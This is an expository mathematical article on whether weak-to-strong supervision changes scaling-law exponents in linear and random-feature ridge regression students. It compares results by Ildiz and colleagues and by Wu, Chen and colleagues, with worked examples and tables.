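# Whether weak supervision changes scaling-law exponents in linear student models

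## Weak labels, linear students and scaling laws

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model trained only on a teacher model's predictions becomes more accurate than the teacher. In linear regression, one can calculate the student's advantage and how it changes as the amount of data grows. The student's error may be smaller by a fixed factor, or it may also fall at a faster rate than the teacher's.

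The question comes from AI safety. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) used small language models to supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues still treat it as an open problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the teacher is fitted to n inputs with true labels, meaning values of the target function plus random noise. In the second, the teacher predicts labels for a batch of fresh inputs, and the student is fitted to those predictions alone. As Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) describe this pipeline in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student has no access to the target, the noise or the teacher's training data, but it is scored by its error against the true target. The inputs have to be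 fresh because a teacher that reproduces its training labels exactly would only return the same noisy labels on the old inputs. The second stage adds no new information about the labels, so any gain must come from how the student filters the teacher's predictions.

### Regression on features

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features, f(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + … + aₚφₚ(x), and training changes only the weights a. The features can be arbitrarily non-linear in the input x. The random-feature model uses p randomly drawn features, which amounts to a two-layer neural network with an untrained first layer. The width p measures model size. Letting p grow to infinity gives the kernel limit. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) describes the finite amount of data as the bottleneck in this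 limit.

Theorists use these models mainly because exact formulas exist for them, but the models also have some connection to practice. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) recalls that very wide networks, suitably parameterised, behave like kernel methods. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that kernel regression approximately describes the fine-tuning of language models. The theory does not cover networks that learn new features as they train.

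Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ²,

where the penalty λ discourages large weights. Letting λ go to zero gives ridgeless regression. If features outnumber samples, many weight vectors then reproduce the training labels exactly, noise included, and the ridgeless limit selects the one with the smallest squared size.

A model f is judged by its excess test error, the average of (f*(x) − f(x))² over new inputs, where f* is the true target. This excludes the noise in the test labels, which no model could predict. If the model is refit many times on the same inputs with new label noise each time, the bias is the squared error of the average fit, and the variance is the mean squared difference between the individual fits and the average fit. The two add up to the excess test error averaged over the refits. A larger λ usually raises the bias and lowers the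 variance.

Papers differ slightly in what they count as variance. Defilippis and colleagues average over the label noise only, so error from an unlucky draw of features counts as bias. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) averages over the teacher's random features, so a student can have variance even if its teacher had no noisy labels.

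Features overlap, and it helps to change coordinates. The covariance matrix of the features has eigendirections, which are combinations of features uncorrelated with one another, and the eigenvalue of a direction is the variance of the data along it. On average ridge regression recovers about a fraction

eigenvalue / (eigenvalue + μ)

of the target's coefficient in each direction. The number μ is the effective regularisation. A direction whose eigenvalue is ten times μ comes out at 91 per cent of its true strength, and one at a tenth of μ at 9 per cent, so μ acts as a soft cut-off between directions the model fits and directions it mostly ignores. It depends on λ, on the sample size and on the width, and it can stay positive when λ is zero. Atanasov and colleagues work out the simplest case, with features of equal variance 1: if there are twice as many features as samples, the ridgeless fit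 has μ = 1, and every coefficient shrinks by half on average. Interpolation therefore regularises too, only without a dial to turn.

### Exponents and constants

A scaling law is a relation of the form

error ≈ C·n^(−g),

with a constant C and an exponent g. A similar law can hold in the width p when width is the bottleneck. Atanasov and colleagues note the practical interest of the exponents, which determine how to divide a computing budget between more data and a larger model.

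With a scaling exponent of g, halving the error takes 2^(1/g) times as much data. That is 4 times as much for an exponent of 0.5, 16 times for 0.25, and 1,024 times for 0.1. Early scaling laws for language models had exponents below about 0.1.

Lowering the constant C reduces the data a student needs by the same factor at every scale. At an exponent of 0.5, halving C cuts the data needed for a given error by three quarters, whether that was a thousand samples or a billion. The benefit of a higher exponent grows with the amount of data. With C = 1 and 10,000 samples, the error is 0.1 at an exponent of 0.25 and 0.01 at an exponent of 0.5. Reaching 0.01 at the lower exponent takes 100 million samples. Constants still matter at any given size, though. If the student with exponent 0.5 had a constant ten times larger, it would do better than the other only beyond 10,000 samples, and worse below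 that.

### The power-law assumptions

Nothing so far guarantees a power law. It comes from two assumptions about the data, which the kernel literature calls the capacity and source conditions:

- the k-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance is k^(−α), with α > 1;
- the target's energy in direction k is k^(−b), with b = 1 + 2αr and r > 0.

The energy of a direction is its contribution to the average of f*(x)². The spectrum exponent α describes the inputs, and α > 1 keeps their total variance finite. The source exponent r describes how easy the target is. The energy beyond direction K adds up to about K^(−2αr)/(2αr), so a large r leaves little of the target in directions where the data hardly vary. In the kernel limit, weights of finite squared size can represent the target if r is above 1/2, but not if it is below. With α = 2 and r = 1/2, for example, b is 3, and the tenth direction has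 a hundredth of the variance of the first and a thousandth of its energy.

The two papers central to this question use different notation. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses α and r as above. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) keeps α but writes the energy exponent b as β. One of its plots has eigenvalues k^(−2) and energies k^(−1.5), which translates to α = 2 and r = 1/8. Its error law changes form at β = 2α + 1, which corresponds to r = 1.

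Wu, Chen and colleagues use the subscript t for the teacher and s for the student. Ildiz and colleagues reverse these, using s for the teacher, which they call the "surrogate", and t for the student, which they call the "target model".

| Quantity | Wu, Chen and colleagues | Ildiz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Energy exponent b | 1 + 2αr | β |
| True labels behind the teacher | n with subscript t | m |
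| Inputs that the teacher labels | n with subscript s | n |
| Student's effective regularisation μ | μ with subscript s,2 | τ with subscript t |

The two rows on sample size refer to different quantities. Ildiz and colleagues state their scaling law in terms of the number of inputs used to train the student, and take the teacher as given, without counting any data used to train it. Wu, Chen and colleagues use the number of true labels used to train the teacher, and express everything else (widths, penalties, the number of inputs the teacher labels) as a power of that number.

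The noise assumptions also differ. The scaling analysis of Ildiz and colleagues requires the noise variance to shrink at least as fast as the error would fall without noise, because constant noise would overwhelm the remaining signal in a ridgeless fit. Wu, Chen and colleagues keep the variance constant in most of their results.

### What the student has to beat

Whether a student has "improved the exponent" depends on the comparison, and the literature makes three of them.

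Papers most often compare the student with its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi define the gain as the teacher's error minus the student's, and Wu, Chen and colleagues ask whether the student's error has a larger exponent than the teacher's. However, a student can outperform a bad teacher and still perform poorly.

One can also compare the student with a model that has the same features, number of inputs and fitting rule but is trained on true labels instead of the teacher's. This is the main comparison in Ildiz and colleagues. Training on the teacher's labels can give better results than training on true ones, because a ridgeless fit distorts whatever labels it receives and a suitable teacher's labels can compensate for that distortion in advance. *What Makes a Strong Model?* measures this separately from the comparison with the teacher, using the student's error after training on true labels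 divided by its error after training on the teacher's.

The strictest comparison is with the best-tuned learner trained on the teacher's true labels, since the n labels used to train the teacher could instead have trained a well-chosen model directly. The benchmark is the minimax exponent, the best that any method can guarantee over all targets with given α and r. Under constant noise it equals 2αr/(1 + 2αr), a result that Defilippis and colleagues credit to Caponnetto and De Vito (2007). Well-tuned ridge regression attains this exponent for r up to 1. For easier targets (r > 1), its exponent stays at the r = 1 value, a failure known as saturation.

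A worked case shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Take α = 2, r = 1/2, constant label noise, unlimited width and as many fresh inputs as true labels. Give the teacher too small a penalty, so that it fits n^0.7 directions, and the student a rather large one, so that it fits n^0.25. The exponent formulas of Defilippis and colleagues and Wu, Chen and colleagues then give the following, with all constants set to 1:

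| Model | Directions fitted at n = 10,000 | Exponent | Error at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 631 | 0.3 | 0.063 |
| Student on the teacher's labels | 10 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Same student on true labels | 10 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| Best-tuned ridge regression on true labels | 22 | 0.67 | 0.002 |

The student has a much better exponent than its teacher, the same exponent as its twin trained on true labels, and a worse exponent than a well-tuned model. Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the twin's gain over the teacher. In this example, that ratio tends to 1, a perfect score, as n grows, but it doesn't compare the student with the well-tuned model.

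### What makes a teacher weak

The word "weak" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the teacher has fewer features than the student. Oliveira and Paquette isolate this kind of weakness by giving the teacher a finite width and unlimited data, so width is its only source of error, and by making the student infinitely wide. Ildiz and colleagues likewise call a teacher weak if it uses only some of the student's features.

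A teacher can also be weak because it was trained on few or noisy true labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a student can outperform such a teacher without being a larger model. In their setup, both use the same features and the same ridgeless rule, and the student can do better if the number of inputs it trains on lies in the right range.

The remaining possibility is that the teacher is badly tuned, and this is the only one that matters in the kernel limit of Wu, Chen and colleagues. In that limit, a student can improve on its teacher's exponent only if the teacher's penalty is too small, which makes the teacher fit too many directions. If the student instead has unlimited inputs, it must also be narrower than its teacher to improve the exponent. The value of a gain depends on why the teacher is weak, because the owner of a badly tuned teacher could have fixed it without training a student,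 while a shortage of features or labels is harder to fix.

The two central results seem to conflict. Ildiz and colleagues prove that for a ridgeless student, even the best possible teacher lowers the error only by a constant factor and gives the same exponent as true labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that a student with a suitable ridge penalty can have a larger exponent than its teacher, and for r up to 1 can reach the minimax exponent even when the teacher's error does not fall as n grows.

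Wu, Chen and colleagues call the earlier theorem by Ildiz and colleagues a negative result and attribute their own different result to regularisation and over-parameterisation, but these are at most part of the explanation. As Zeinalpour and Najafi point out, Ildiz and colleagues measure improvement over training directly on the target, whereas Wu, Chen and colleagues try to improve on the teacher's exponent, so both theorems can hold.

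## Where the exponent of a single ridge model comes from

The baseline for all of these comparisons is the scaling law of one ridge model fitted once to true labels. Its exponent depends almost entirely on how the effective regularisation μ shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Replacing random data with a formula

The test error of a ridge model is random because it depends on the inputs and noise in the training set. With many samples, though, it hardly varies from one draw to the next. A deterministic equivalent is a formula for the value it stays close to. Atanasov and colleagues explain the idea as replacing the sample covariance matrix with the population covariance matrix in the algebraic expression for the fit. This works if one also replaces the penalty per sample, λ/n, with a larger number, μ.

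In the kernel limit, let s_k be the fraction of the target's coefficient that the model recovers in direction k:

s_k = k^(−α) / (k^(−α) + μ).

Defilippis and colleagues get μ from a single equation,

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … + λ/μ = n,

which works like a budget. The n samples pay for the directions the model fits, with a half-fitted direction counting as a half, and the penalty uses up the remainder. If D is the sum of the squares s_k², the two parts of the error are

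bias = Σ_k (1 − s_k)² k^(−b) / (1 − D/n),

variance = σ² D / (n − D),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The sum in the bias is the target energy that the model misses. The divisor corrects for the luck of the draw: Atanasov and colleagues show that D/n is the share of the noise-free error due to the particular inputs in the training set. With a power-law spectrum the divisor stays between 1/α and 1, so it can change the constant of the scaling law but not the exponent.

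Defilippis and colleagues prove that the formula is accurate to within a relative error of roughly n^(−1/2) + p^(−1/2), provided the features are well-behaved enough for certain averages over them to concentrate. A relative guarantee matters because the test error shrinks as a power of n, and an absolute guarantee would become useless once the error fell below the tolerance. They also find that the formula closely matches simulations with 300 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, although nobody has checked the concentration assumption for those images.

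### Balancing bias and variance

We can write μ as n^(−αz), where z lies between 0 and 1. The direction numbered n^z then has eigenvalue μ, so the model resolves about n^z directions.

The bias has two sources. Beyond direction n^z, the model misses nearly all of the target's energy, which adds up to about n^(−2αrz). Below direction n^z, it recovers most of each coefficient but still misses a fraction of about μk^α. The lost energy there is

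μ² · Σ k^(2α(1−r) − 1), summed over k up to n^z.

If r is below 1, the terms near the cut-off dominate this sum, and the total is again about n^(−2αrz). If r is above 1, the first few directions dominate, the sum stays bounded, and the loss is about μ² = n^(−2αz). One expression covers both cases:

bias ~ n^(−2α·min(r,1)·z),

apart from a logarithmic factor at r = 1 exactly.

The variance is simpler. Each resolved direction is one coefficient estimated from n noisy labels, and it contributes an error of about σ²/n. With n^z such directions,

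variance ~ σ² n^(−(1−z)).

Raising z speeds up the fall of the bias and slows down the fall of the variance. The slower of the two sets the pace for large n, so the best choice makes the two exponents equal:

2α·min(r,1)·z = 1 − z, which gives z = 1 / (1 + 2α·min(r,1)).

The error of the best-tuned model then has the exponent

2α·min(r,1) / (1 + 2α·min(r,1)).

For r up to 1 this is the minimax exponent.

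To reach this balance, the penalty has to change with the sample size. When the penalty sets the cut-off, μ is about λ/n, so the right choice is λ ~ n^(1−αz). With α = 2, that means a penalty growing as n^(1/3) for a target with r = 1/2 and shrinking as n^(−1/3) for a harder target with r = 1/8. (Some papers penalise the mean squared error instead of the sum, and their λ is smaller by a factor of n.)

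The argument doesn't depend much on the spectrum being an exact power law. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) collects upper and lower bounds on the error of ridge regression that hold for general spectra and finite sample sizes. The bounds match up to constant factors and contain the same three terms: the loss in the resolved directions, the energy of the unresolved ones, and σ²/n times an effective number of fitted directions.

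### Saturation

The min(r,1) in the exponent is the saturation of ridge regression, and it comes from the sum over resolved directions. For example, if α = 2, the target is very easy (r = 2) and the model resolves 10 directions, then μ = 0.01 and all the directions beyond the tenth together hold about 10^(−9) of energy. But the model also shrinks the first coefficient, which the data determine best, by 1 per cent. Because that direction has an energy of 1, the shrinkage adds 10^(−4) to the bias, which is nearly all of it.

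The penalty causes this because, to keep noise out of the weak directions, ridge regression also has to shrink the strong ones a little, and for easy targets that shrinkage is the main error. With α = 2, the exponent of ridge regression cannot rise above 4/5 under constant noise, while the minimax exponent at r = 2 is 8/9. Researchers had observed the effect and conjectured the limit for decades before *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Li and Zhang, 2024) proved it. The paper's limiting exponent, 2/(2 + β) with β = 1/α, is the r = 1 value in the formula above. Other training methods, such as gradient descent, do not have this limit.

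### Fitting the labels exactly

In the ridgeless limit, λ/μ drops out of the budget equation, and the s_k have to add up to n by themselves. For a power-law spectrum their sum is a constant times μ^(−1/α), so

μ ~ n^(−α), and z = 1.

With α = 2 the constant is π/2, which puts the cut-off of a ridgeless fit to 1,000 samples at about direction 637.

If the labels have no noise, only the bias remains, and the exponent is 2α·min(r,1). This is always larger than the exponent of tuned ridge regression on noisy labels. For α = 2 and r = 1, the two exponents are 4 and 4/5. Some papers reported exponents that seemed to beat the classical optimum, and *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) showed that this was because they had studied noiseless labels. An earlier explanation was that the classical results describe the worst case and the new ones the typical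 case, but the typical-case calculation also gives the classical exponent when the labels are noisy.

With constant label noise, setting z = 1 gives the variance an exponent of 0, and more data eventually stop helping. The height of the resulting floor takes two lines to derive. Because the sum of the s_k is proportional to μ^(−1/α), the sum of their squares is smaller by a factor of exactly 1 − 1/α. So D = n(1 − 1/α), and

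variance = σ² D / (n − D) = σ²(α − 1).

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) found this value in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. Earlier work had established the plateau but not its height. They give the value as a total test error of ασ² because they include the noise in the test labels. Their derivation starts from a non-rigorous formula for the error, but in their simulations with Gaussian features, the error at 1,024 samples was already close to ασ² for a range of α.

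A steep spectrum makes the floor higher because it has fewer weak directions over which an interpolating model can spread the noise it fits. When the eigenvalues decay slowly, there are many such directions, and noise spread thinly over them has little effect on predictions for new inputs. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a general test based on the ratio k/r_k, where r_k is the total variance beyond direction k divided by the next eigenvalue. If the ratio tends to zero as k grows, the noise eventually does no harm; if it tends to infinity, the error from noise grows without limit. For a power-law spectrum, the ratio tends to α − 1, the same number that appears in the floor.

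The floor appears only once the bias has fallen below it. Cui and colleagues put the crossover at a sample size of σ^(−1/(α·min(r,1))), up to a constant. This can be very large when the noise is low and the target is hard, and at smaller sample sizes the learning curve looks noiseless.

### A worked example: α = 2 and r = 1/8

Later sections return to one case, with eigenvalues k^(−2) and target energies k^(−1.5), so that α = 2, r = 1/8 and 2αr = 1/2. The formulas above give these errors at unlimited width:

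| Fit | Noise variance σ² | Exponent | Error at n = 10,000 | Error at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless | 0 | 1/2 | 0.042 | 0.0042 |
| Best-tuned ridge | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| Ridge with λ fixed at 1 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.17 | 0.053 |
| Ridgeless | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Since α − 1 = 1, the floor in the last row equals the noise variance. The bias and the floor are equal at about 1,750 samples. With a tenth of the noise variance, they would be equal at a hundred times as many samples.

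In the third row, the penalty λ is untuned and stays at 1. This gives z = 1/2, below the best value of 2/3, so the model resolves too few directions and its bias falls only as n^(−1/4). This model has a better exponent than the one that interpolates the noise, but its error is still larger at 10,000 samples. By a million samples, its error is about half that of the interpolating model.

Cui and colleagues measured source exponents similar to 1/8 on real data. They estimated α and r for four combinations of dataset and kernel: two on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), one on Fashion-MNIST and one on a table of superconducting materials. Their estimates ranged from 0.046 to 0.15 for r and from 1.2 to 2.7 for α. Across the four combinations, the noiseless exponent 2αr is therefore between 0.25 and 0.36, and the tuned exponent under noise is between 0.20 and 0.26.

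They then compared these predictions with learning curves not used in the estimates and found good agreement. The ridgeless fits levelled off when the added noise was large, and on Fashion-MNIST a single curve showed both the fast decay and the plateau. The test was less decisive for tuned ridge regression, because the noisy and noiseless exponents are too close at these values to tell apart on the superconductor data. The estimates of α and r also shift somewhat depending on how the power laws are fitted.

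### Limited width

Now let the model have p = n^γ random features. With unlimited data, the budget equation becomes s₁ + s₂ + … = p, so a model with p features can resolve only about p directions. The penalty and the sample size impose their own limits. If λ = n^(−κ), the tightest of the three sets the cut-off:

z = min( (1 + κ)/α, 1, γ ).

Defilippis and colleagues derived the error exponents for this case, and Wu, Chen and colleagues use them as the scaling law of the teacher:

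bias exponent = min{ 2α·min(r,1)·z , γ + (2α·min(r,1/2) − 1)·z },

variance exponent = 1 − z.

The first bias term and the variance term are the same as in the kernel limit. The second bias term comes from the randomness of the features and contributes an error of about (n^z/p)·μ^min(2r,1), which falls as 1/p when the number of resolved directions is fixed. For r ≤ 1/2, this error never exceeds the first bias term, so width matters only through z. For easier targets, with r > 1/2, it can exceed the first bias term, and the model then needs many more features than the number of directions it resolves.

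In the worked example r is below 1/2, so the bias exponent is z/2 and the variance exponent 1 − z. Three cases show how to read them:

- *Too few features.* With p = n^(1/2) and a weak penalty, z is 1/2. The bias exponent is 1/4 and the variance exponent 1/2, so bias dominates. Adding samples at the same width would barely reduce the error.
- *Too much noise.* With ample width and λ = n^(−0.8), z is 0.9. The bias exponent is 0.45 but the variance exponent only 0.1. A larger penalty would help, and more features would not.
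- *Too few samples.* With noiseless labels, no penalty and more features than samples, z is 1. The bias exponent is 1/2, and only more data can lower the error substantially.

The same formulas give the scaling law in model size. When data are plentiful and width is the bottleneck, the error falls as

p^(−2α·min(r,1/2)).

In the example this is p^(−1/2), which has the same exponent as the law for noiseless data. But the exponent in p stops improving at r = 1/2, whereas the noiseless exponent in n improves up to r = 1. The difference is due to the randomness of the features.

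How wide does a model have to be to reach the best exponent under constant noise? Defilippis and colleagues find a minimum width of n^q, with

q = 1 − α·min(2r,1) / (1 + 2α·min(r,1)).

For α = 2, q is 2/3 at r = 1/8, 1/3 at r = 1/2 and 3/5 at r = 1. With a million samples, that is on the order of 10,000, 100 and 4,000 features. As the target gets easier, the number of features needed first falls and then rises. It rises because the best error at r = 1 is so small that the random-feature error would otherwise exceed it. An earlier bound by Rudi and Rosasco required n^(2/3) features at r = 1/2, or 10,000 where 100 are enough.

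For targets with r below 1/2, a narrow model can also reach the best exponent without a ridge penalty. In the example, a ridgeless model with n^(2/3) features has z = 2/3 and reaches the best exponent of 1/3, because its width limits how many directions it can fit. This stops working as the width p approaches the sample size n. The ridgeless error diverges at p = n, which the exponents do not show, and the noise floor returns for widths that grow faster than n.

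### Gradient descent and one-pass training

Large models are rarely trained by solving a ridge problem, so it matters how far these exponents carry over to gradient methods. Training time can take the place of the penalty. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) follows the training of a linear model on power-law data and finds that the model learns directions with large eigenvalues first. Stopping early therefore leaves directions with small eigenvalues mostly unfitted, much as a positive μ does.

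Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compare gradient descent with ridge regression problem by problem. If gradient descent is stopped at a time inversely proportional to the ridge penalty, its error is at most a constant times that of ridge regression on any linear regression problem that meets their assumptions. On some problems, gradient descent has a better exponent. Over the power-law class, it attains the minimax exponent for every r.

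The constants are harder to determine. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) compares predicted and simulated errors for ridge-type methods and for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The benefit of early stopping over a ridgeless fit depends on the spectrum, the sample size and how the target spreads over the directions. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) derives exponents for models that start from an estimate fitted to a related dataset with the same underlying weights.

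Stochastic gradient descent that sees each sample once does worse on hard targets. According to Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, it attains the minimax exponent only if r is at least (α − 1)/(2α), which is 1/4 for α = 2. The worked example has r = 1/8, below this threshold. Training becomes unstable if the step size exceeds a fixed limit, so a single pass over n samples resolves only about n^(1/2) directions, while the best fit needs n^(2/3). Up to logarithmic factors, the error then falls as n^(−1/4), the same rate as for ridge regression with λ fixed at 1.

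## Ridgeless students: the best possible teacher changes only the constant

A ridgeless student trained on noiseless true labels has the exponent 2α·min(r,1). A teacher might improve on this by supplying labels that help the student learn better than the true ones do. Ildiz and colleagues (ICLR 2025) derive the best labels any linear teacher could supply. Their formulas show why the gain is only a constant factor and how large that factor is.

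The teacher can be any linear function of the features, and its coefficients can be chosen with full knowledge of the target, the spectrum and the student's sample size. The student has more features than samples and interpolates the teacher's labels on n fresh inputs. The baseline is the same student trained on true labels. If even a teacher chosen this way cannot change the exponent, neither can one that has to learn from data.

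### The error of a student that interpolates its teacher

The notation of the previous section carries over. The student recovers a share s_k of whatever coefficient its labels contain in direction k, and misses the share

ζ_k = 1 − s_k = μ / (k^(−α) + μ).

Let Ω be the sum of the squares s_k² divided by n, let e_k be the target's energy in direction k, and let g_k be the teacher's coefficient in that direction as a multiple of the true one. A teacher with g_k = 1 everywhere is the truth itself. In these terms, the risk formula of Ildiz and colleagues reads

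error = Σ_k e_k · [ (1 − s_k g_k)² + Ω/(1−Ω) · ζ_k² g_k² ] + σ² · Ω/(1−Ω).

The first term in the brackets is the systematic error. The teacher multiplies the true coefficient by g_k, the student then shrinks it by the factor s_k, and the term measures how far the product g_k s_k is from 1.

The second term comes from interpolation: the student has to reproduce its labels exactly, including the part that comes from directions it cannot resolve. It fits that part with a mixture of the wrong directions, as it would fit random noise, so the unresolved part of the labels, ζ_k² g_k² e_k, has the same multiplier Ω/(1−Ω) as the noise variance σ².

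For true labels, the bracket simplifies to ζ_k²/(1−Ω), which is the bias formula for a single model. With α = 2, Ω is close to 1/2 and 1/(1−Ω) is close to 2. A direction far too weak for the student to learn therefore adds about twice its energy to the student's error. Half of this is the energy the student fails to capture, and the other half is error that the unlearned signal causes in other directions. Labels with no signal in that direction would avoid the second half.

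### The best teacher and the best mask

Each g_k appears only in its own bracket, so one can choose the best value direction by direction. The bracket is a quadratic in g_k, and its minimum is at

g_k = s_k / ( s_k² + Ω ζ_k²/(1−Ω) ).

This equals 1 where s_k = Ω. In stronger directions, the best teacher's coefficient is larger than the true one, to make up for the student's shrinkage. In weaker directions it is smaller, because the student would turn most of that signal into noise. The increase is never large, peaking at a factor of (1 + √Ω)/(2√Ω) where s_k = √Ω, or 1.21 for α = 2.

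The following table works this out for α = 2 and 1,000 samples. The errors are multiples of the target's energy in each direction.

| Direction | Share the student recovers | Best teacher's coefficient (truth = 1) | Error with true labels | Error with the best teacher | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.52 |
| 410 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
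| 637 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For α = 2, the switch from exaggeration to understatement occurs at direction 0.637n, which is 637 here. For any power-law spectrum, its position is proportional to n, so the best teacher for a student with less data keeps fewer directions.

The true coefficients are the best teacher only when all features have the same variance. In this case, s_k equals Ω in every direction, so the best g_k is always 1. A student with twice as many features as samples then loses half of every coefficient, but a teacher that exaggerated the coefficients would add as much scatter as it removed in bias.

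Adjusting every teacher coefficient separately is demanding. Ildiz and colleagues also consider a simpler kind of teacher, which has the true coefficients on some features and omits the rest. They call the choice of features a mask. A masked teacher is like a small model with unlimited data.

The rule for the best mask takes one line. If the teacher keeps direction k, the student's error there is ζ_k²/(1−Ω) times the energy. If the teacher drops it, the error is the energy itself. Dropping is better when

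ζ_k² > 1 − Ω.

For α = 2, the cut-off is 0.989n, just before the table's row for direction 1,000, where the error with true labels is already above 1. The mask keeps some directions that the ideal teacher would shrink, because keeping them at full size is better than dropping them.

A masked teacher's labels can thus train the student better than true labels, but the student never outperforms that teacher. The student's error is the dropped energy, which is all of the teacher's error, plus the student's own error in the directions that the teacher kept. For a hard target with α = 2 and r = 1/8, the masked teacher has about 0.48 times the baseline error and its student 0.64 times. With the ideal coefficients, these fall to 0.42 and 0.62. This weak-to-strong generalisation is unusual because the student beats an identical student trained on true labels but does worse than its teacher. In the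 same paper's image-classification test, the students beat their teachers but did worse than identical students trained on true labels.

### Why the exponent cannot move

Putting the best g_k back into the bracket gives the lowest error that any teacher can achieve in direction k. Divided by the error with true labels, it is

ratio_k = Ω / ( (1 − ζ_k)² + Ω ζ_k²/(1−Ω) ).

The noise term is the same for both kinds of labels. The target's energy has cancelled, so the ratio depends only on the spectrum and the sample size. As a function of ζ_k, the denominator has its minimum at ζ_k = 1 − Ω, where it equals Ω and the ratio is 1. At the two ends, ζ_k = 0 and ζ_k = 1, the ratio is Ω and 1 − Ω. It follows that

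min(Ω, 1−Ω) ≤ ratio_k ≤ 1

in every direction, and the same bounds hold for the total error.

In a very strong direction, a share Ω of the student's noiseless error comes from the random draw of inputs and the rest from shrinkage. The best teacher cancels the shrinkage but can't reduce the error from the random draw. In a very weak direction, the error with true labels is 1/(1−Ω) times the energy in that direction. The best teacher removes the signal from the labels, which reduces the error to the energy itself. Between these extremes, at s_k = Ω, the two corrections cancel and the best teacher gives no improvement over the true labels.

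For a power-law spectrum, Ω tends to (α−1)/α as n grows. The student's error with the best teacher is then at least c times its error with true labels, where c is the smaller of (α−1)/α and 1/α. This factor is 1/2 for α = 2, 1/6 for α = 1.2 and 1/5 for α = 5. Even the best teacher can't change the exponent, because the ratio of the two errors stays between fixed positive numbers.

This bound is a short consequence of the paper's formulas, although the paper argues differently. To prove their scaling proposition, Ildiz and colleagues discard the systematic error and keep only part of the scatter. For hard targets they add it up between the two cut-offs, at 0.637n and 0.989n when α = 2, and for easy targets over the directions before the first cut-off. What remains already decays no faster than the baseline. They conclude that with the best teacher, as with true labels, the error falls as

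n^(−(b−1)) if b < 2α + 1, and n^(−2α) if b > 2α + 1,

where b = 1 + 2αr, so both cases have the exponent 2α·min(r,1). The bound by ratios is slightly more general, since it holds for any target, including one whose energies do not follow a power law.

Both arguments concern the formula, which is less certain to match an actual student's error under power laws. The paper's guarantee requires the eigenvalues to stay between fixed positive limits as the number of features grows. Under a power law they do not. With α = 2 and 500 features, for example, the largest is 250,000 times the smallest. The guarantee also limits only the absolute gap between formula and error, so when the error is small, the gap could still be large relative to it. The evidence that the formula works here is therefore mostly numerical.

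### How large the gain is

For large n, integrals can replace the sums over directions, and the ratio of total errors without noise then has a closed form. For r below 1 it is

(α−1)^r · cos(πr) / ( α · (1 − 2r) ),

with the limiting value π√(α−1)/(2α) at r = 1/2. For r above 1, the strongest directions dominate the error and the ratio is simply (α−1)/α.

In the worked example with α = 2 and r = 1/8, the baseline error is about 4.18·n^(−1/2), and the best teacher reduces it to 2.57·n^(−1/2), a ratio of 0.616. Since the exponent is 1/2, the student would need 1/0.616² ≈ 2.6 times as much data to reach the same error with true labels. The best mask gives a ratio of 0.638, equivalent to 2.5 times the data.

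The mask alone therefore achieves 94 per cent of the possible reduction in error. About 84 per cent of the baseline error is in directions beyond the mask's cut-off, where the student does best with no signal. Exaggerating the strong coefficients adds little when the target is this hard.

The value of the gain depends on r, as these figures for α = 2 show:

| Source exponent r | Exponent in n | Error relative to true labels | Equivalent increase in data |
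|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 20 times |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.6 times |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.2 times |

The error ratios are all of the same order, but when the exponent is small, a modest improvement in error greatly reduces the number of samples needed. With r = 0.05, a student with the best teacher needs a twentieth of the samples. A constant factor can therefore be useful even though it does not grow with n. If noise is low, the first two rows are the relevant ones for the real datasets that Cui and colleagues measured.

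Ildiz and colleagues plot the worked example with 500 features, and their simulated errors lie on the theoretical curves. Both kinds of teacher give lower errors than true labels, and the curves have similar shapes. However, the gain shrinks as the sample size approaches the number of features. With p = 500, the formula gives a ratio of 0.65 at 50 samples, 0.70 at 200 and 0.89 at 450. The curves also bend away from straight lines on logarithmic axes. In a repeat of the experiment with 5,000 features and the same sample sizes, they follow the power law much more closely.

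The paper's proof that a mask strictly helps at a given finite n and p covers only α above 4 and a limited range of sample sizes. The plotted example shows the same improvement at α = 2, so the restriction probably comes from the method of proof.

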